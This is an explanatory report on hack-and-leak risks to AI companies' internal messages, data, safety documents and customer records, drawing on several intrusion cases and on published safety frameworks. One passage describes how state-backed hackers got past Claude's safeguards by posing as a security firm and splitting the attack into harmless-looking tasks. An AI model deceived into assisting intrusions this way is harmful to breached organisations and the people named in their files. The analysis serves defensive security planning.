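# Hack-and-leak attacks on AI companies' messages, data and documents

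## What softer targets are, and why they are less protected than model weights

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind make AI systems by training large models on large amounts of text and other data. Training produces a set of numbers called the model weights, and anyone with a copy can run the model on their own machines, beyond the company's control. AI companies guard weights more closely than anything else they own, and most public rules on AI security concern the theft of weights by a rival, a criminal group or a foreign state.

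Hacktivists are people or groups that break into or disrupt computer systems to advance a political or moral cause, and they usually want something to show the public. Model weights are a poor fit because they are hundreds of billions of numbers, with no readable text that could embarrass the company. AI companies hold plenty of material that would suit hacktivists better, including staff messages, safety teams' reports of what went wrong in testing, and customers' names, bills and conversations. These are softer targets, which are valuable assets that more people and systems can reach, under fewer controls, than the weights.

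### What an AI company holds besides its weights

Four kinds of asset matter most to attackers who want to publish what they steal. Messages are the emails, chat messages and forum posts that employees write to one another, such as an engineer's complaint that the launch date leaves no time for testing. Training data include the text from which a model first learns and post-training data, which are the examples, expert answers, tasks and grading rules that shape its behaviour afterwards. A typical item of post-training data is a question about a lease, with an answer that a hired lawyer wrote for the model to imitate. Safety documents are internal records of a model's dangers, tests, incidents, safeguards or conduct rules, such as a memo on a test version that gave a user dangerous advice. Customer records range from billing addresses to saved chats, such as one in which a user asked about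 a rash.

These categories overlap. Algorithmic insight, meaning knowledge of how to train or run models better, fits into a few sentences, and two researchers discussing a training run in a chat channel may write it down there. An archive of messages can therefore contain trade secrets as well as gossip.

An exposed database is a store of records that someone has set up wrongly, so that anyone on the internet who finds it can read it without a password. Any of the four kinds on this list can end up in one, so it is not a fifth kind. For example, a table of customer chats that was behind a login is still a customer record after a technician's mistake exposes it.

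### Hack-and-leak operations and their neighbours

In a hack-and-leak operation, someone gains unauthorised access to private material and then publishes it to turn opinion or institutions against its owner. Shires (2019), in *Hack-and-Leak Operations*, observed that cybersecurity specialists tended to study the intrusion and set aside the public debate, while media scholars studied the leaked documents without considering how they were obtained. Shires argued for treating the combination as its own category.

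Several other events look like hack-and-leak attacks from the outside. In an exposure, nobody breaks in, but someone has left the material open by mistake. In an insider leak, the person who discloses the material, such as an employee or contractor, had legitimate access to it. In extortion, the attacker breaks in and threatens to publish the material unless paid, so it may never appear if the victim pays. In plain data theft, the thief keeps, uses or sells the material, and publicity would only hinder this.

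One kind of event can turn into another. A thief who copied a customer file to sell it may publish it if no buyer appears, and a spy agency may decide a year after an intrusion that the emails it collected would be more useful if leaked to the press. Because "hack-and-leak" describes the whole operation, from theft to publication, a security team watching the intrusion usually cannot tell which kind of event it is dealing with.

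The anthropologist Gabriella Coleman gave the best-known definition of activist hack-and-leak in *The Public Interest Hack*: "a computer infiltration for the purpose of leaking documents that will have political consequence". Coleman uses "public interest" to mean that the hack and the documents interest the public, and she adds that such a hack need not be in the public interest in any simply positive sense. She also requires that the hackers advertise the intrusion, so she excludes a mid-1990s case in which somebody took documents from the Church of Scientology's servers and released them to an online discussion group but never disclosed how they had got them. Her definition also excludes other acts that people call hacktivism, including defacing websites, flooding them with traffic, deleting files, publishing passwords or card numbers, and posting an enemy's email to settle a private score.

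The remaining hack-and-leaks fall into two classes. In the first, hacktivists declare their motives and set out to expose wrongdoing, as in the hacks of the security and intelligence contractors HBGary and Stratfor and the spyware seller Hacking Team. In the second, the hackers advertise the break-in but obscure their purpose. Coleman includes in this class the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures by a group calling itself Guardians of Peace, and the 2016 theft of emails from the US Democratic National Committee. A persona named Guccifer 2.0 claimed credit for the email theft, which most security experts traced to Russian intelligence.

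Coleman's list of cases from 2008 to 2017 has 19 entries, and in 16 of them the haul consisted wholly or partly of emails. The exceptions are two makers of surveillance software and a phone-cracking company, where hackers took technical files. So the record, as far as it goes, is mostly a record of people stealing messages. (It is a list of hacks that drew attention, and emails are the sort of thing that draws attention, so it does not show how often hackers tried for something else.)

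A leaker's declared motive may be false. Shires built his argument on the release of Saudi foreign ministry documents by a group calling itself the Yemen Cyber Army, and he suggests that the group may have been a trial run by the same Russian actors who later targeted the Democrats. If an AI company's messages appeared online under a hacktivist group's name, the name alone would not establish who had leaked them.

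The security writer Bruce Schneier uses a broader term, organizational doxing. To dox a person is to publish their private details online, and Schneier extends the word to institutions. Kilovaty (2018), in *Doxfare*, quotes his description of individual and state hackers "out to make political points by revealing proprietary, secret, and sometimes incriminating information". Kilovaty's own term, doxfare, covers only state-sponsored operations, so a leak by a hacktivist group with no government behind it is organizational doxing but not doxfare. Doxfare has three stages: the intrusion, the leak, and the attribution, when accusations and denials are exchanged over who did it.

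### A file that an activist finds open

An activist might come across an AI company's safety memos on a server with no password, copy them and post them with a statement about reckless development. The motive and the publication would be the same as in a hack-and-leak operation, but the activist would not have broken in.

Something close to this happened in 2010, when activists from the Anonymous movement flooded the website of ACS:Law, a British law firm that had sent thousands of letters demanding money for alleged piracy. When the firm restored the site after taking it down, a configuration error left all its email open to visitors. Anonymous copied the email and put it on the file-sharing site The Pirate Bay. Coleman treats the case inconsistently, calling it a hack but leaving it off her list of public interest hacks. Earlier, in 2002, a Seattle resident named Bev Harris found the voting-machine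 company Diebold's source code and internal mailing lists online and tried to interest journalists in them. Coleman says this case foreshadowed the tactic but was borderline, because nobody had hacked anything to get the files.

The stricter definitions exclude the safety memos. Coleman's requires an infiltration, and Kilovaty defines sensitive data as data that an intruder can get only by hacking into closed systems. Schneier's description centers on revealing secrets, and it fits the memos much better. It makes sense to separate how the material got out from what somebody then did with it. The memos got out through an exposure, and an activist then published them. If the activist had found a password among the memos and used it to enter another system, anything taken from that second system would have been hacked.

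Only the company or its supplier can fix an exposure, by finding and closing the open data store before a stranger finds it. Anyone can stumble on such a store, so the risk depends little on how skilled hacktivists are. The harm to the people named in the files is the same as in a break-in.

### What makes a target softer

Whether a target is softer than model weights depends on how many people and systems have access to it, how many suppliers hold copies, and whether the company's published security rules cover it. A supplier here is any outside company that stores or processes the AI company's data, such as a software host or a data-labelling firm.

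Access to model weights can be much more tightly restricted than access to softer targets. Anthropic's (2026) notes on changes to its safety policy include non-binding plans from October 2024 to end all standing high-privilege access to weights. Employees who needed access would get it temporarily, with only the permissions they required, after justifying the request, getting approval and confirming it on a hardware device. Researchers would use tools that gave them no direct access to the weights. The company also planned to plant fake weights as decoys to catch intruders.

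By contrast, Anthropic shares its Risk Reports widely. These set out how dangerous the company judges its models to be and why it thinks the danger acceptable. Under the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July, Anthropic publishes the reports with some passages removed. The complete text goes to at least 200 employees, the board, the trust that helps oversee the company and, in some circumstances, outside reviewers. Every employee with regular clearance gets a version with minimal redactions.

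Anthropic deliberately lets many employees read the full report so that they can object if the public version misleads. A safety document that only five people could open would be harder to steal but also much harder to check, so the company has accepted some loss of security for the sake of accountability. Until July 2026, all regular-clearance staff were to receive the unredacted reports. The company then limited access to 200 people, saying that some of the information is highly sensitive and that the company keeps growing.

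The number of suppliers is harder to establish. Weights can stay on closely watched machines run by the company or its cloud provider, whereas a firm typically rents its chat and email from software companies and sends its support tickets and invoices to other suppliers. OpenAI's main safety document, the *Preparedness Framework*, requires continuous vetting and monitoring of third-party suppliers once a model reaches a "High" level of dangerous capability. Neither OpenAI's framework nor Anthropic's gives the number of suppliers that hold copies of each kind of material, so outsiders can apply this measure only roughly.

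The same material can be exposed by one measure and well protected by another. Only a handful of staff may be able to see a billing record, even though a payment processor and a support contractor also hold it. An internal safety memo may have several hundred readers but never leave the company's own systems. Outside labelling firms often produce post-training data, so they have a copy before the AI company does.

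### What the rules in force cover

The third measure can be checked against published texts. Since 2023 the larger AI companies have issued frontier safety frameworks, which state how they will handle the most serious risks from their most capable models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counts twelve companies with such policies in its comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

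Anthropic's current text is version 3.4 of the policy, from July 2026. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is at version 3.1, published in April. OpenAI has two documents. The first is its Preparedness Framework, which dates from April 2025. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company announced in August that it was rewriting this framework, after one of its unreleased models had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The second, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, sets out how the company meets two pieces of public regulation.

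Those two are the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53). Both date from 2025.

| Text | Model weights | Other assets | Attackers in view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Developers should argue strongly that theft of weights will not lead to catastrophe; the standard rises with capability | Rules on who reads Risk Reports; no security standard for messages or customer records | Small teams, well-resourced groups, top-tier states, insiders |
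| Google, version 3.1 | A security level for each dangerous capability | Review of training data for tampering, as one possible measure | Insiders, well-resourced non-state actors, state-type hacking groups |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Strict limits on access, strong authentication | Need-to-know access to systems and data in general; supplier vetting | "External and internal adversaries" |
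| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Encryption, approval by several people, detailed logs | Training data and customer data count as critical assets | Insiders; no outside group in particular |
| EU code of practice | Specific safeguards for unreleased weights | General network security, which protects other assets in passing | Non-state outsiders, insiders, others the company expects |
| SB 53 | Companies must describe how they secure unreleased weights | No security rule | Internal or external parties |

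None of the six mentions hacktivists, though several phrases in the last column are broad enough to include them. A company that defends its weights against organised criminals is presumably also defending them against less skilled activists, but this inference holds only for the weights. Google reasons that the low- and medium-resourced groups who would gain most from a model's help with weapons are unlikely to be skilled enough to steal its weights. That may well be right, but such a group might still manage to steal an email archive.

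Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, listed hacktivists among the attackers its security standard aimed to stop from stealing weights, alongside criminal gangs, terrorist organisations and corporate spies. That standard was part of ASL-3, the third of the company's AI Safety Levels, which are bundles of safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy because it had decided that fixed lists of controls for future models were too rigid. The company still promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, so hacktivists are probably still within scope, but the current policy does not say so explicitly.

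AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* suggested that OpenAI's 2025 framework should state which attackers the company planned to withstand and which it did not, citing Anthropic's policy as the inspiration. Anthropic's policy has since become more like OpenAI's on this point.

These frameworks reasonably focus on weights because their purpose is to prevent catastrophes, which OpenAI defines as single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage. Stolen weights could plausibly contribute to such an event because, as Google explains, whoever holds them may be able to remove the safeguards and use all of the model's dangerous abilities. It is hard to see how a leaked argument between two managers could do the same. Google's security levels come from a scale that the research institute RAND devised for protecting weights, which grades defences by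 how capable an attacker they should stop. Google recommends a level slightly above RAND's second for models that could give serious help with weapons, cyberattacks or mass manipulation, and the fourth for models that could replace its own AI researchers.

The case for protecting softer assets less than model weights is weaker for some assets than for others. Algorithmic insight could help a rival or a hostile state build a dangerous model without stealing one, and detailed safety documents may describe how testers got past a model's safeguards. For models that substantially speed up AI research, Google recommends the third security level and no higher for the weights, but sets no level for the workflows used with them. This is partly because it expects the speed-up to come from models combined with workflows, which makes the weights matter less by themselves.

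Of the three companies, OpenAI names the most assets other than model weights. Its governance framework describes a security programme that protects "critical assets", including model weights, training data and customer data. The list does not mention messages or safety documents, although the wording could cover them. But of the four groups of measures the framework then describes, two deal with weights or access to them, one with insiders and one with audits and testing. This grouping is probably based partly on the EU code, which has nearly the same headings for security measures.

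Google mentions training data once among its security measures, as something to check for tampering, because an attacker could corrupt the model by corrupting the data. That check would not detect an attacker who copied and published the data without altering them. Anthropic's 2024 plans included clearance levels and compartments for "training techniques and hyperparameters" (hyperparameters are the settings that govern a training run). This is the closest any of these companies comes to a published rule on algorithmic insight, but the plans were non-binding and the current policy does not repeat them.

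Regulation can also create soft targets. SB 53 lets a company redact parts of the safety documents it must publish, for instance to protect trade secrets or public safety, but requires it to keep the unredacted information for five years. The act has no matching rule on how to protect the retained copy. Anthropic has a comparable voluntary plan to centralise logs of all its critical AI-development work, so that it can search them for security threats and for misconduct by people or AI systems. This should make insiders easier to catch, but it also puts a detailed record of the company's internal work in one place. How soft a target that record becomes depends on who can query it.

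If a frontier framework doesn't mention a protection, that is only weak evidence that the company lacks it. Google notes that other security considerations may lead it to protect a model more strictly than its framework requires, and Anthropic writes that its policy is not meant to be comprehensive. OpenAI has outside auditors assess its general security programme against ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security that applies to ordinary company data as much as to weights. Customer records also fall under privacy and breach-notification law. Outsiders have much less evidence about how companies protect messages and unpublished safety documents. OpenAI's certificate shows that auditors have examined its system of controls, but not how many people can search the company's chat history.

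## Which assets a hacktivist could reach

To publish an AI company's private files, an attacker needs a way in, such as a stolen password, a software flaw or a supplier with weak defences, and the skill and money to use it. They also need enough time inside before the company notices and shuts them out. The files must be small enough to copy out and publish in a form that other people can use. A company can protect an asset by preventing any one of these four conditions.

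The conditions affect one another. A skilled intruder sets off fewer alarms and so has more time. An exposure removes most of the need for skill. When the Chinese AI company DeepSeek left a database open to the internet, for example, strangers could read it without breaking in. Time and volume are the most closely connected, because an intruder must stay longer to take more data.

### How long the copying takes

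A connection of 100 megabits a second, about what a good home line offers, carries 45 gigabytes an hour. At that speed, someone could copy 1.1 terabytes, the amount one man took from the Walt Disney Company in 2024, in just over a day. A petabyte (1,000 terabytes) would take about two and a half years.

| Haul | Size | At 100 megabits a second | At 1 gigabit a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text of a million chat messages | 200 megabytes | 16 seconds | 2 seconds |
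| 100,000 expert answers for post-training | 600 megabytes | 48 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Weights of a large model | 1 terabyte | 22 hours | 2.2 hours |
| Disney's chat archive, with attached files | 1.1 terabytes | 24 hours | 2.4 hours |
| Raw training data | 1 petabyte | 2.5 years | 93 days |

Only the Disney size comes from a real theft. The other sizes are estimates based on assumptions of 200 bytes per message, 1,000 words per answer, and 500 billion two-byte numbers for the weights. The size for raw training data is a round figure.

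The most data an intruder can take is the connection's speed multiplied by the time before somebody cuts it. If a company caught and cut off every intruder within an hour, it would lose at most 45 gigabytes over a 100-megabit-per-second line, a small fraction of a large model's weights. But the text of a million messages would be gone in the first 16 seconds. Fast detection therefore protects large assets better than small ones. To protect a safety memo of a few pages, the company has to keep intruders from opening it.

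Size alone does not protect the weights either. On these assumptions, they take up slightly less space than the Disney archive, which one person copied and put online. The weights are harder to steal because access to them is limited.

Raw training data is the only asset protected by its size. Even at 10 gigabits a second, moving a petabyte would take about nine days, the traffic would be hard to miss, and the thief would need somewhere to store the data. But a hacktivist who wanted to show that a company had trained its model on pirated books would need only a list of file names, which is as easy to steal as a memo.

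A leaker with a large archive has to search it before release or hope that journalists will. A gigabyte of plain text holds roughly 170 million words, which would take one person more than a year to read at 250 words a minute without a break. AI has made searching easier. Smith (2025), writing in Fortune, quoted Anthropic's warning that AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) can scan huge sets of stolen data more efficiently than any human.

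### One man posing as a Russian group

In July 2024 a group calling itself NullBulge released 1.1 terabytes of material from Disney's private channels on Slack, a workplace chat service. The material included messages, details of unreleased projects, login credentials and source code. According to Red Sky Alliance's *Disney Thief Pleaded Guilty*, NullBulge claimed to be a hacktivist group protecting artists' rights and seeking fair compensation for them. Disney is not an AI company, but the theft went from break-in to publication, so it can be checked against all four conditions.

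NullBulge turned out to be one man from Santa Clarita, California, Ryan Mitchell Kramer. *Santa Clarita Man Agrees to Plead Guilty to Hacking Disney Employee’s Computer*, published by the U.S. Attorney's Office in May 2025, gives the prosecutors' account. In early 2024 Kramer posted a program online that supposedly made AI art but contained a hidden file that gave him access to the computer of anyone who installed it. A Disney employee downloaded it that spring on a personal computer, which gave Kramer access to an account where the employee stored personal and work passwords. Kramer used one of them to enter the employee's Slack account, and in May he copied the contents of thousands of Disney channels.

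In July Kramer contacted the employee by email and on Discord, pretending to belong to a hacktivist group based in Russia. He threatened to release the employee's personal information along with Disney's data. The employee did not reply, and on 12 July Kramer published everything, including the employee's bank and medical records. He also admitted getting into the computers of at least two other people who had installed the program.

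Kramer pleaded guilty to accessing a computer to obtain information and threatening to damage a protected computer, felonies that each carry up to five years in prison. A federal judge sentenced him to 15 months, according to MyNewsLA. The hearing was on 15 May 2026, according to Hoodline's *Santa Clarita Man Sentenced For Disney Slack Hack* (2026).

The hacker got in through a Disney employee's home computer, where the company's security staff had the least control. The scheme took some skill, but prosecutors describe no accomplices and no large budget. He also had plenty of time, since roughly two months passed between the copying and the release. SecurityWeek's *Man Admits Hacking Disney and Leaking Data Disguised as Hacktivist* reports that Disney opened its investigation only after NullBulge had announced the theft. Copying the 1.1 terabytes evenly over the whole of May would have taken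 about 3.3 megabits a second, less than streaming a high-definition film. He could have copied it that slowly, though nobody outside the case knows whether he did.

It is doubtful that Kramer counts as a hacktivist, someone who breaks in to advance a cause. The main evidence that he had a cause is a statement he wrote for a group he had invented. He published under a political banner and seems to have chosen his victims to match it. 404 Media reported that he targeted users of a popular interface for the image generator Stable Diffusion. Prosecutors mention no demand for money, but they call the group fake, and he used the archive to threaten one employee before he used it for anything else. Publishing that employee's medical records did nothing for artists. Yona, in *Man Pleads Guilty To Disney Slack Hack Attack*, concluded that the attacker was one person with unclear motives, which seems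 right.

He fits Coleman's category of hackers who advertise the break-in and obscure its purpose. Shires suspected that a state had posed as activists in the Saudi case, whereas here a private citizen posed as foreign activists. His motive matters little to which assets a hacktivist could reach, because a sincere campaigner against AI art could have used the same trick on an AI company's employee and would have met the same obstacles.

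### From a help forum to OpenAI's code

On 25 July 2026, researchers from the security company Hacktron used OpenAI's public help forum to get into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees, and from there into the company's private code. Three of the researchers, who publish as rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, described how they did it in *Hacking OpenAI* (2026).

The forum runs on software from another company, Discourse, and people sign in with their OpenAI accounts. The researchers thought that whoever controlled the forum might be able to use this shared login to get into other OpenAI services. They took control of the forum through a flaw in a component it used to process images. A separate mistake in OpenAI's login system then let them take over the accounts of people who signed in to the forum. OpenAI's employees, like many of its customers, connect ChatGPT and the coding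 agent Codex to other services they use. One of these connections led to the repository where OpenAI keeps its internal code.

To demonstrate this without reading anything sensitive, the researchers used an employee's Codex to propose a harmless change to that code, then stopped. The flaws could also have let an attacker take over the ChatGPT account of anyone who signed in to the forum, presumably including their saved conversations.

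The effort took less than 72 hours. The researchers began examining the forum's image handling on 23 July and had control of the forum by about 06:00 UTC on 25 July. They sent OpenAI a report that morning, showed in the afternoon that they could access employee accounts, and stopped testing at about 15:30. OpenAI confirmed a fix at 22:50, roughly 14 hours after the first report. Discourse had its own fix ready on 27 July and published a notice to other forum owners the next day.

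OpenAI paid the researchers $6,500 through its bug bounty programme, which rewards outsiders who report security flaws. It noted that the payment was for the flaw on its own side and that the programme explicitly excluded testing of the forum. The researchers therefore had permission for only part of what they did, although they reported it promptly and OpenAI treated them as helpful. The exclusion would not have deterred a hacktivist, who would be acting without any permission.

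The 72 hours leave out earlier work, much of which a newcomer would have to repeat. Hacktron had begun studying the leading AI companies some months before, and its researchers had already looked into Discourse. They also had help from Claude Opus 4.8, a commercial model from Anthropic, which examined the image component and found that it lacked some security fixes. Even so, the team was small and the model was on general sale.

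OpenAI's 14-hour fix was fast by most standards, but the 14 hours began only when the researchers reported their own intrusion. Nothing in their timeline suggests that OpenAI had noticed them earlier, though it may have had alarms that it did not tell them about. About 17 hours passed between the takeover of the forum and the fix, long enough for a 100-megabit-per-second line to carry 765 gigabytes. The researchers showed that an attacker could get in, but they deliberately did not test how long an attacker could keep that access or how much data could be copied. They wrote that connected services could in theory have included Slack and email as well as code.

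### Through Anthropic's suppliers

In October 2026 a start-up called Cathedral told Anthropic that its researchers had got into Anthropic's internal data and messaging systems. Former members of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting body associated with Elon Musk, had founded Cathedral months earlier. The Washington Post broke the story, which Tangermann (2026) retold in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*. Cathedral's AI agents exploited weaknesses in business software that Anthropic used, and in less than 12 hours they had reached meeting transcripts, salary details, job offers and Slack messages.

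According to Cathedral's account in Inc. Russia, the Slack messages included discussions of Anthropic's most advanced models. The start-up worked under Anthropic's bug bounty programme, reported its findings in early October and told the makers of the affected software, whose names remain secret for security reasons. It said it had kept its access to data to a minimum, in line with accepted industry practice.

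Anthropic confirmed the intrusion but disputed its importance. It said Cathedral had reached only a "limited set" of sales, human resources and IT systems, which held contact details for some customers and partners and basic user account records. It said Cathedral had not reached customers' conversations with Claude, source code or model weights, and that Anthropic had found no evidence of anyone else using the same weaknesses. Anthropic disconnected the affected services and restored them once the suppliers confirmed their repairs. It accused Cathedral of exaggerating the consequences for national security and of breaking the bounty rules by not disclosing everything it had done inside the systems.

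Despite their different tones, both accounts say that outsiders entered through suppliers' software and reached internal business records. They differ most in emphasis over Slack, which Cathedral lists among its finds but Anthropic leaves out of its summary of sales, human resources and IT systems. This difference matters because hacktivists have stolen staff messages more often than anything else. Both companies had reasons to shade the story. Cathedral gains from alarm because it sells cybersecurity to at least three federal agencies, and Anthropic had just filed to sell shares to the public when the story appeared.

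Anthropic said that its monitoring had flagged some of Cathedral's activity before the start-up reported it, and that it shut off access "the same day". This could mean the day of the alert or the day of the report. If Anthropic acted on the alert, a hacktivist would have had only hours and would have needed to know what to take. If it acted only after the report, a hacktivist who sent no report might have had much longer. Twelve hours at 100 megabits a second is enough to copy 540 gigabytes, which is ample for messages and salary tables.

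Outside experts mostly blamed the suppliers' software and Anthropic's handling of it. Alex Stamos, who runs information security at the AI start-up Cognition, reviewed the findings, called them serious and said Anthropic could have managed its outside software better. In TRT Haber's *Anthropic 12 saatten kısa bir sürede yapay zeka girişimi tarafından hacklendi*, security researchers called the incident a basic lapse involving third-party software, not a sophisticated AI attack. In TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, Darin Fredde of Ridge Security credited Anthropic for its alarms and quick containment but wanted an independent check that the routes were closed.

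### How ordinary systems lead to valuable ones

All three intrusions began in systems that a company would be unlikely to list among its most sensitive: a home computer, a help forum, and sales or personnel software. Each was valuable because it gave access to other systems. Kramer found stored passwords, Hacktron found a shared login and accounts that employees had linked to other services, and Cathedral found supplier software with access to Anthropic's records. People set up such connections to save time, and each one gives an intruder whatever access its owner has. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs told TechRadar that a company's security can be no more mature than that of the weakest vendor it integrates with.

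Messages are probably the easiest asset to reach this way. One Disney employee's account gave access to thousands of chat channels. Large companies tend to let many employees read each channel because that makes it more useful. If researchers discuss how to train models in these channels, the same account could expose algorithmic insights. Code repositories can also contain such insights, and Hacktron gained enough access to OpenAI's to propose a change.

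Safety documents are small files, so the risk of theft depends almost entirely on how many people can open them. Suppose that each employee's account has a 1 per cent chance of being compromised in a given year, and that the chances are independent. For a document that five people can read, the chance that at least one account is compromised is about 5 per cent. For one that 200 people can read, as with Anthropic's full Risk Reports, it is 87 per cent. If the chance per account is a tenth as large, the figures are half a per cent and 18 per cent. These rates are invented, and an intruder with a compromised account may still need a hardware key or an approved device to open the file. But the risk rises quickly with the number of readers, so a company that wants its staff to check its safety claims has to defend the accounts of everyone it gives access.

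A hacktivist would have an easier time getting a list of an AI company's customers than their conversations with its models. Cathedral got contact details and basic account information, which a sales team needs every day, but not conversations with Claude, which were stored elsewhere. Hacktron's route could have exposed conversations, but only those of people who signed in to the forum.

A hacktivist may be able to get post-training data without breaching the AI company, because firms such as Mercor, which supplies expert-written examples, hold their own copies. Neither Hacktron nor Cathedral reported reaching model weights.

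These cases are a small and biased sample, since intruders seldom write about their failures and companies seldom announce the attacks they stopped. In the one visible failure, Anthropic said that the start-up Cathedral had spent several days trying to break into Anthropic's own software before turning to suppliers. This suggests that the software held up against a funded professional team, and that the next team will target suppliers.

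### Whether activists could do the same

One could object that these cases are weak evidence about hacktivists. Hacktron and Cathedral are professional firms with strong AI tools. Cathedral has raised $160 million, and one of its founders was chief data officer at the Pentagon. Only Kramer resembles a lone activist, and he stole from an entertainment company through a careless download. On this view, the cases confirm that experts can get into AI companies but don't show that an amateur can.

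The usual reply is that the tools are getting cheaper and easier to use. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group probably backed by the Chinese state had used Claude for most of the work in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations. CBS News' *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its Claude AI chatbot in cyberattacks* cited MIT Technology Review's point that AI agents cost less than professional hackers and work faster and at a larger scale. Smith reported Anthropic's conclusion that groups with less experience and fewer resources might now be able to carry out large attacks.

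That evidence supports the reply less firmly than it first appears. A state-backed group ran the 2025 campaign, so it is hardly an example of amateurs doing well, and only a few of its attacks succeeded. The word "potentially" also makes the statement a forecast. But Anthropic had little to gain by telling the public that its own product made hacking easier, and the hackers got past Claude's safeguards with a fairly simple deception that an activist could also try. They persuaded Claude that it was working for a legitimate security firm, and they split the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless.

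Hacktron's account gives a better idea of which skills a tool can replace. The AI model did the tedious part, reading through a software component and noticing what was missing from it. People chose the forum as the target, guessed that its login might open other doors, and decided to look at the image component because they knew the main program was hard to break. An activist can buy the kind of help the model gave. It is harder to tell from these cases whether current models can also supply that human judgment to somebody who would not know to ask for it, though the models have kept improving since July.

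Cathedral's case is ambiguous evidence that they can. TechRadar reports that human researchers failed for days and that AI agents then found a way in within 12 hours. But Anthropic says the start-up changed its target at the same point, from Anthropic's own software to its suppliers'. Either change could explain the success. If the suppliers' software was as weak as the researchers quoted by TRT Haber thought, competent people might have got through it without agents. That would make Cathedral's tools less impressive, but it would also weaken the objection, because a less skilled intruder could also find a basic lapse.

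Defenders can buy the same tools, and both teams' findings led to fixes, so a fall in the price of attacks does not necessarily mean that more attacks on AI companies will succeed. But the firms that act on what the tools find benefit most, and an AI company has to rely on dozens of suppliers, some with far smaller security teams, to act as quickly as OpenAI did in July.

### What hacktivists mostly do

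Most hacktivists never attempt anything like these break-ins. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, counts incidents across the EU, and its 2025 figures put hacktivism behind almost 80 per cent of them. Distributed denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website with traffic until it stops responding, made up 77 per cent of all incidents. Hacktivists launched most of these floods and criminals only a small part, according to ENISA's *EU consistently targeted by diverse yet convergent threat groups*. A flood copies nothing. The site goes down for a while, and the files behind it stay where they were. (The ACS:Law email leak followed a flood, but only by accident.)

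The two percentages give a rough idea of how much hacktivism is something other than flooding. If hacktivists launched every flood, their other activity would account for slightly under 3 in every 100 incidents. If criminals launched a tenth of the floods, hacktivists' floods would make up about 69 in every 100 incidents, leaving about 11 for their other activity. On these assumptions, between one in 27 and one in seven hacktivist incidents would not be floods. Those would include defaced websites as well as data thefts, which the percentages don't separate, so break-ins followed by a leak must be a small fraction of what hacktivists do.

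The targets differ as well. Public administration accounted for 38 per cent of the incidents in ENISA's count, and ENISA's *Public administration increasingly targeted by DDoS attacks* found that hacktivists mainly used DDoS attacks against it. A ministry's website is a convenient target for a protest about a war or an election. Activists who object to AI would have to choose different victims and learn a different method. ENISA's count also covers only the EU, while most leading AI companies are American or Chinese.

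By contrast, the *Threat Landscape Report 2025* from CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for the EU's own institutions, attributes 38 per cent of the activity CERT-EU recorded in 2025 to spying and to intruders securing access for later use, and 30 per cent to crime. That leaves at most about a third for hacktivism and every other motive. Floods of traffic against public websites are easier to see and count than quiet intrusions, so a body that watches its own networks closely will find a larger share of spies than one that counts incidents across a whole continent.

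How often a type of attack happens is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. ENISA called ransomware, malicious software that locks up a victim's files until they pay, the threat with the greatest impact in the EU, although hacktivism accounted for the most incidents. The hacks on Coleman's list are far fewer than the floods of traffic, but they include the 2016 theft of the Democrats' emails. An AI company's security team can reasonably expect nearly all the hacktivists it meets to try only to take its website offline, but it also has to plan for one who tries to break in.

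None of the three cases here involved a hacktivist group leaking a frontier AI company's internal material. Kramer leaked material from Disney. Hacktron and Cathedral got into AI companies and published descriptions of what they had done, but not the files. In 2023, an intruder read staff messages on an internal OpenAI forum but did not publish them.

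## Internal messages and the 2023 breach of OpenAI's forum

Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details about the design of its AI technologies from an online forum where employees discussed their latest work. (This was a private staff forum, not the public help forum that Hacktron entered in 2026.) The public learned of the breach on 4 July 2024, when the New York Times published an account from two anonymous people who knew about it. Most of what outsiders know comes from that article, which the Honolulu Star-Advertiser also ran as *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024).

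### What the hacker reached and whom OpenAI told

The hacker did not get into the systems where OpenAI houses and builds its AI. ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* (2024) reported that the hacker was also believed not to have obtained training data, algorithms, results or customer data, but did not say who believed this. The belief is hard to reconcile with the theft of design details unless "algorithms" means only the code. A forum post explaining why a change to training worked would reveal the part of the algorithm that a rival would care about.

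OpenAI's executives told the staff about the breach at a meeting in San Francisco in April 2023 and informed the board. They decided not to tell the public because the hacker had taken nothing about customers or partners. Nor did they think national security was at stake, since they took the hacker for a private person who had "no known ties" to any foreign state. OpenAI reported the breach to no law enforcement agency, not even the FBI.

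OpenAI's decision not to tell the public fits the general pattern of breach-notification law, which mostly protects people whose personal data a company has lost. A company that loses only its own trade secrets usually does not have to disclose the theft. OpenAI's belief that the hacker was a private individual is harder to assess, because nobody has published the evidence for it. The phrase "no known ties" to a foreign government describes only what OpenAI had found out. The FBI might have been able to check, but OpenAI did not inform it.

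If the executives were right that the hacker was a private individual, a determined hacktivist could probably have reached the forum too, and so could a foreign intelligence service, which is what worried some of OpenAI's employees. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), sorts attackers into five classes, the lowest being roughly one person with some security experience, a few days and up to $1,000. The experts consulted for the study judged that even this class could feasibly exploit exposed passwords, wrongly configured systems and employees who fall for a trick. OpenAI's hacker may have been more capable than that.

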